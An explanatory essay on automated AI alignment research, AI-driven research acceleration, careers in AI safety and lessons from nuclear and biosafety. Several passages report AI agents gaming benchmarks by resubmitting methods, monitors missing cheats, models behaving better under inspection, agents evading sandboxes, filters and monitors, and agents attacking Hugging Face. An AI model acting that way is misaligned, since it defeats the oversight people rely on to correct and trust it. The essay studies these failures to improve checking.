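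The score came from three to five benchmarks per fault. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

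For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on an extra benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

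Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the 28.

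The comparison does show that repeated attempts have become cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours each costs about $960, not counting the computers that train the models. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover. The paper's title is suitably cautious. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had claimed more in an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

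### Two research papers that failed

The same model did much worse on questions that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

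The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The researchers nevertheless gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

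Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the problem was probably not limited to one model. Newer models may do better. But the contrast with the ten faults is informative because Opus 4.8 did both jobs, and it succeeded where a computer could measure its progress.

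### What the companies say about their own research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) adds that much of the evidence METR couldn't publish has several plausible interpretations.

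Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. On average, they said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The number comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

Both figures can be true even if the employees are right. Suppose AI makes half the work of building a better model 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. The whole job then takes 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. The unaffected half takes up 92% of the new total. People who can do that half become more valuable, at least until AI can do it too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

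Anthropic's safety policy has an acceleration threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but said those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document for its new Mythos 5.2 model, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the acceleration threshold. The next day, Anthropic told prospective investors that the company had met it, judging by what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress.

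By March 2028, OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its staff several weeks. OpenAI did not mention this in the 81-page document describing the model's abilities and risks, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

Neither company says AI can replace its researchers yet. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could not build their successors without people but might do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. How long human skills remain useful therefore depends partly on what companies and governments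 decide.

### Which work will last longest?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute divide safety work into "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A task is crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and fuzzy if they can't clearly specify what counts as success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

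Running experiments is mostly easy to check, since code either works or doesn't. AI agents already do much of this work, so people whose main skill is turning someone else's idea into working code are most at risk of being replaced. Many fellowships select and train people for this skill.

Choosing questions is harder to automate. Agents didn't need human direction once Chen and colleagues had supplied the benchmarks, but somebody had to decide what to measure. If nobody has noticed a fault, the agents have no benchmark for it. A researcher who can spot a new kind of bad behaviour and design a test for it will probably stay useful longer than one who improves scores on existing tests.

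Judging whether a system is safe is harder still, because nobody can release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from honesty tests, simulated attacks and studies of weaker models. People aren't especially good at this either, so their judgement may be wrong even though it is needed.

Unlike other safety work, accepting responsibility depends on law and custom as well as ability. Directors who sign off a share offering can be liable for false statements in it, whereas an AI model can't be sued or dismissed. This work will probably remain with people, but it needs few of them, and their sign-off provides little assurance if they can't follow the reasoning behind what they approve.

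Persuading institutions also depends partly on trust in the person making the argument. AI can draft a bill or summarise the evidence, but a legislator may want to know who will defend the proposal at a hearing and whether that person gave good advice last time. Such trust takes years to build, which is a disadvantage if only a few years are left.

### Why someone has to check the checker

Companies can use AI to supervise AI, as Chen and colleagues did. They had Opus 4.8 check their agents for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those cases became a reported result.

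But 2.4% is only the cheating that the monitor caught. To find out how much it missed, someone would have to plant examples and count how many the monitor found. If it found 80 out of 100, the estimated number of cheats would rise from 39 to about 49. That estimate would be too low if the agents' own cheats were subtler than the planted ones, so the person planting them needs to know what subtle cheating looks like. If another AI did that job, someone would still have to check that AI.

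Kirgis and colleagues met a similar problem. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing the reviewer's judgement also requires a good paper, and only someone who can recognise a good paper can supply one.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to, because models with similar training are likely to share blind spots. If three models each miss 10% of dangerous flaws, and half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 50 of every 1,000 flaws will get past all three. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number would be one.

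Bowkis and colleagues think AI research will also contain errors that people find unusually hard to notice. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people catch. Some mistakes will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. The proposed remedies are to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither yet solves the problem of combining evidence that shares the same hidden flaw.

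Future checkers also need training, and researchers now learn judgement partly by running experiments and seeing them fail. If employers give that work to agents and hire fewer beginners, they may save money for a few years and then find that nobody can tell good research from bad. But cheaper experiments could also increase the demand for people, because someone has to interpret the extra results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues announced agents that outperformed people on one alignment problem, and said the field had far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

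### Should people move now or train for years?

Rodriguez's advice to apply for jobs before Christmas depends on her view that AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She cites a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. If only a year remains and changing careers takes three months, a person has nine useful months, so waiting one more month wastes over 10% of them. If ten years remain, the same delay wastes less than 1%.

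Zabel therefore favours influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move quickly, and doing research that will be useful soon. Someone who expects decades of work has more reason to study difficult theory, build a reputation in government or learn how complex systems fail. Changing direction is also easier early in life. 80,000 Hours advises people under 30 not to cling to skills just because they have spent time on them, but warns that young academics who change fields may damage their chances of a university job.

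Recent forecasts have been wrong by wide margins. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously but not to base a whole career on one, especially since the fastest measured progress has been on well-defined tasks.

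### A doctorate or a fellowship?

Suppose Ruth, a computer science graduate, has offers of a five-year doctorate and a four-month fellowship. On the short forecast, AI will do nearly all research in two years, and on the long one, in fifteen. She expects to need three months to find a job after the fellowship. She counts each month of the doctorate as a quarter of a month's useful work, since much of it is learning, and guesses that the training will double the value of each month she works afterwards.

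| Choice | Two-year forecast | Fifteen-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 24 − 7 = 17 months | 180 − 7 = 173 months |
| Doctorate | 24 × ¼ = 6 months | 60 × ¼ + 120 × 2 = 255 months |

On these figures, Ruth should take the doctorate unless she thinks the short forecast is at least 88% likely. This seems to contradict the advice to move at once because the table gives every month equal weight. If AI is about to pass a point of no return, a month of work beforehand might matter ten times as much as an ordinary month. With that weighting, the fellowship is the better choice once the short forecast is about 43% likely. Ruth's decision therefore depends as much on whether she could affect the outcome in two years as on when she thinks AI will take over research.

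It also depends on whether the fellowship leads to a job. Because there are more trainees than new posts, she might have only a 50% chance of getting one. Her expected 17 months would then fall to 8.5, not much more than the doctorate's six.

Ruth should ask the university to hold her place for a year. She could do the fellowship, look for a job and work for about five months before deciding. If she then took up the doctorate, she would have 236 useful months on the long forecast instead of 255, about 7% fewer. When she decided, she would know whether the fellowship had led to a job she wanted to keep and whether newer agents were still failing at open-ended research.

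## Which lessons from nuclear and biological safety carry over to AI?

Ruth also wants to know whether AI safety will be a settled occupation by the time she finishes training. Health physicists in 1950 and biosafety specialists in 1970 were in much the same position; they had useful work, few colleagues and no recognised qualification. How their occupations developed is a rough guide to her prospects, though it could be a poor one because AI differs from reactors and bacteria.

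### The three fields compared

| | Nuclear safety | Biological safety | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What created the first paid posts | A secret weapons programme, 1942 | A secret weapons programme, 1940s | Donations to a small institute, 2000 |
| Time from first posts to a certification exam | 18 years | About 50 years | No exam after 26 years |
| Shared method for measuring risk | Probabilistic risk assessment | Containment levels matched to estimated danger, with no agreed accident rate | None; evaluations measure what a system can do or tends to do |
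| Event that forced change | Three Mile Island, 1979 | The 1974 moratorium (biosafety); the 2001 anthrax letters (biosecurity) | The agent incidents of 2026, so far |
| Who employs the experts | Power companies, laboratories, hospitals, government | Universities, laboratories, companies, government | AI companies, donor-funded non-profits, state institutes, universities |
| Who regulates in the United States | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), through grants; separate federal rules for select agents | No single federal regulator; some state laws |
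| Funding after the alarm passed | Licensed posts survived; arms control lost its largest private donor | Required posts survived; grants to prepare hospitals roughly halved | The alarm has not passed, and grants are still rising |

AI safety looks slow to certify its members partly because it had only a few dozen full-time workers for 15 of those 26 years. The Health Physics Society had 628 members four years before its first examination, and the biosafety association had just over 800 in the decade when it introduced its own. AI safety probably reached 628 people in 2023 or 2024, so for its size it is only slightly behind. Deciding what to examine is a bigger obstacle. Health physicists could ask a candidate how to measure a radiation dose, but AI safety has few questions with such well-established answers.

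### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern treaties, deterrence and rivalry between states. A newer group deals with safety rules within a single country, which is closer to what reactor operators and health physicists do. Hatz found this newer work quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power and aviation.

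In reply to critics, who often say that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare, Hatz argues that the differences can make a comparison useful, because it can also teach us why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, many scholars have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most stress that software would be much harder to monitor than uranium.

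Her reply is sound, but the optimism she found is weak evidence that the lessons will work. She included only works that tried to learn from the nuclear case and discussed it in some depth, and people who think the comparison is worthless rarely write such works.

### "Accidents build professions faster than warnings do"

The history of nuclear power supports this claim. Experts were complaining about operators' training four years before the Three Mile Island accident, but the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), only after the accident, less than nine months later. AI companies have behaved similarly. METR's staff moved into Anthropic about three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

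Warnings about distant dangers seem to achieve the least. According to AI Impacts, the physicist Leó Szilárd had foreseen by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction could be used in explosives, and he persuaded the British authorities to keep his patent secret. A case study that Hatz reviewed found that Szilárd's efforts to prevent a catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success.

The Asilomar conference is the best counterexample, because recombinant DNA had not hurt anyone when biologists stopped their experiments. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined for MIRI what it might teach people preparing for advanced AI. She interviewed two of the organisers and the geneticist George Church (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). She found that all scientists observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it and some disagreed with it.

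Several things made that warning unusually effective. The experiments were already possible, so the danger seemed immediate. Three of the five organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience, who agreed on recommendations the next day.

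Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers 15 or more years away, which was what most people in AI safety were doing when she wrote. She also noted that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Both differences have since shrunk, so Asilomar is a better precedent for AI in 2026 than it was in 2015. Some of the most eminent AI researchers now warn about AI risk, and AI agents have broken into real companies.

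It is still an awkward precedent, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent and the precautions were never tested. Grace gives an example of how little such precautions might achieve. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, it only delays the end by about a month.

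The same example shows why nobody should rely on accidents to build a profession. An accident has to be bad enough to alarm people but small enough to leave them able to respond. Even then, they may not have long to act. Hatz describes how governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, before the Cold War made agreement impossible.

### "Promotion and regulation must be separate"

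The Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's trust by promoting reactors while also judging their safety. Asilomar is further evidence that people judge their own work leniently. Three of the scientists involved noticed that colleagues thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who first challenged Paul Berg's plan to put a tumour virus's DNA into bacteria, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

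Companies are the main promoters of AI, so splitting a government agency would leave most of the conflict of interest in place. An equivalent separation would give someone outside the company the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to use. Embedded evaluators don't have that power, and Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own risk thresholds.

The case against strictly separating promotion from regulation is that the promoter may have the most power to enforce the rules. NIH has both funded and policed research for fifty years, and universities obey it because it can withhold their funding. A separate agency with no grants to withhold might have had far less influence in 1976. The arrangement has drawbacks besides the conflict of interest. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes committees of NIH employees that control access to human genetic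 data. They can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

Separation can also weaken over time. The NRC has no duty to promote reactors, but it is under political pressure to approve them faster.

Some works in Hatz's review propose that private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the models itself where safety depends on the result. This seems the most useful form of the lesson because it keeps the most important judgements away from anyone the developer pays, and the government would need to recruit only one fairly small technical team.

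### "Funding rules can create posts before licences exist"

American universities had to appoint biosafety officers to receive some NIH grants, long before officers could be certified. Grace thinks the funders' cooperation was plausibly quite important, since it forced almost all biological researchers to follow the NIH Guidelines. She also found that companies, which didn't have to follow the Guidelines, did so more rigorously than most universities. The companies had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to avoid trouble.

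No funder in AI has NIH's power over the people doing the dangerous work. NIH provided most of the money for the research it regulated, while frontier developers get theirs from investors and customers. Coefficient Giving could require every organisation it supports to appoint a safety officer, but those organisations don't build the most capable models.

A government could put a similar condition in its contracts. For instance, a developer that wanted to sell to the defence ministry might have to employ a named person with the authority to stop a release. This would work only while the developer wanted the sale enough to comply.

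China has relied on regulation instead. Its 2026 AI ethics-review measures require institutional ethics committees, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Committees alone may do little to create an occupation, since their members usually have other jobs.

### "Firms police one another when one accident hurts them all"

Reactor owners inspect one another because a meltdown at one plant threatens them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would also damage the whole AI industry's reputation. Trout thinks insurance could give companies a stronger reason to act.

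An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay, and insurers may charge too little in order to win business. Trout argues that the benefits are most likely to outweigh these problems when a catastrophe would harm outsiders. Passengers can avoid an airline that crashes, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyber-attack may never have been the developer's customers, so the developer loses fewer sales by being careless.

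Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Each would then help pay for the others' disasters, as reactor owners do. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, though he states that his employer did not fund the research.

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that peer inspection would carry over to AI. Most electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could lend staff to inspect one another's plants. AI developers are direct rivals, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn valuable secrets. Anthropic was reluctant to make such secrets public even in METR's report. Trout himself lists the race for market share among the reasons AI companies may take too little care.

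The industry's first joint response to the Hugging Face attack was modest. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia and other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share security tools, according to Reuters' *Nvidia forms industry alliance for open AI security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nvidia, which wants to promote openly available models, also used the announcement to argue against blanket restrictions on them. Cawley's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. In nuclear power, INPO would have achieved little if the companies with the largest reactors had stayed out.

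Public Citizen is the group whose lawsuit forced the NRC to regulate operators' training. In its *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, the group's director of AI policy called the idea that voluntary initiatives could replace government an "illusion". *Beyond Training* (2026) also rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four ways to govern AI models in use. Some of the checks it considers need a trusted outsider to certify the results, which self-regulation lacks by the paper's definition. The paper acknowledges that an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

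*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful. It draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI safety. Two of its seven recommendations are for national regulators, which fits INPO's experience at Peach Bottom, where its criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant.

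AI companies have so far mostly written their own rules. Twelve had published policies on the dangers of their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In nuclear power, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) backed its equivalent standards with visits by other companies' staff and grades that a chief executive's peers would see.

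### "A field with few donors can shrink quickly"

Arms control research lost its largest private donor when the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding it, and biosecurity lost the Sloan Foundation's support. AI safety non-profits depend even more visibly on one funder, Coefficient Giving.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 counts against this lesson. AI safety had about 400 full-time workers by that year's count, and more than twice as many by 2025. Part of the increase came from better counting, but there is no sign that the field shrank. Companies and governments were hiring, and Coefficient Giving was still making grants. But no donor of similar size could replace it if it left.

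Such a loss might not reduce the total number of AI safety workers much, because AI companies could hire many of those who lost their jobs. It would mainly reduce the number who work outside the companies. A researcher who moved from METR to OpenAI, for example, could no longer give the public an independent opinion of OpenAI. Fees set and collected by a regulator would protect evaluators better than a second large donor, who could also lose interest.

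### Where the comparison breaks down

Norman Rasmussen's team could spend about three years estimating the chance of a meltdown because reactors change slowly. An AI study of that length begun in late 2023 would have started with chatbots and ended after agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hatz suspects that the most relevant nuclear comparison may now change faster than scholars can publish. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed at which AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Because AI changes quickly, a certificate in AI safety would need frequent renewal, and an examiner two years out of practical work might struggle to write the questions.

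AI also has many more uses than nuclear power. INPO can check whether a plant's courses teach what each job requires because every plant does the same thing. A single AI model may write software for a bank, advise a nurse and help a burglar, so nobody can list everything its safety staff need to know. Several works in Hatz's review suggest controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, as governments control uranium. Chips are physical and come from few suppliers, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

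Much of the evidence about AI is commercial property, which changes who can see it. The US government owned the laboratories where both older fields began. It kept many secrets, but it could order safety measures and share the results when it chose. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, told Grace's project that he suspected an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now, partly because competition and commercial pressure have grown. Berg advised scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive, which is no longer possible in AI.

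Unlike a pump, an AI model may perform better when an inspector is watching, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model as a piece of equipment. Safety staff have met this problem before in people, such as the laboratory workers in the 1987 study whose lapses the researcher found only by watching them secretly. The remedy for AI is similarly to watch the system during its ordinary work as well as in tests. Companies can record far more of what an agent does than any safety officer could see in a laboratory, but the records are useful only if somebody can understand them.

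The lack of an accident rate is harder to overcome. Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times and it never breaks out of its sandbox. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true breakout rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A company that ran the agent ten million times a year could have up to 3,000 breakouts, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use.

Probabilistic risk assessment may underestimate the risk of an AI agent escaping undetected. It would multiply the chance that the sandbox fails by the chance that a monitor misses the breakout, but an agent capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor.

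Biologists have never agreed on an accident rate for laboratory-made flu either, yet biosafety acquired officers, an association and an examination, so a profession can form without an agreed rate. The lack of a rate is a bigger problem for insurers. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk, which makes it hard for a market for insuring against it to develop. Trout's jointly owned insurer would have to set its first premiums largely by judgement.

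Some researchers want AI companies to write safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A developer might argue that its model can't escape, and that if it did, monitors would stop it before it caused serious harm. Reviewers could then challenge each step without having to agree on a single number.

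Safety cases depend heavily on their reviewers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers would also be tempted to assume that their systems are safe.

### Is AI safety just the newest safety discipline?

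Kasirzadeh thinks AI safety should draw on three principles shared by aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity. Engineers build in backups, they monitor systems continuously so that people can notice and correct faults, and they combine technical standards with rules that change as evidence accumulates. She argues that treating AI as an exception would mean relearning hard lessons. Her approach also has a political advantage, because legislators could regulate failures they can observe without first agreeing on the chance of human extinction.

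The opposing view is that AI's worst dangers have no precedent. Grace judged AI risk more novel than the risk from recombinant DNA. She observed that a new disease probably still calls for gloves, quarantine and hospital beds. People who worry about AI expect things like government by non-humans, for which no proven policies exist. Safety engineering has also improved largely by studying failures, which is impossible after a failure that humanity doesn't survive.

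Kasirzadeh's view fits most of what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic misconfigured its security tests, and an OpenAI agent got past a faulty internet filter. Engineers in any older field would recognise these as ordinary containment failures and know how to look for others. She proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one pilots use. Nuclear history strongly supports this, since the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about the lesson of Davis-Besse.

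A near miss is most useful when the later accident has the same cause, as with the stuck valves at those two plants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. But nobody yet knows whether such behaviour is an early form of resistance to human control or a separate problem that looks similar.
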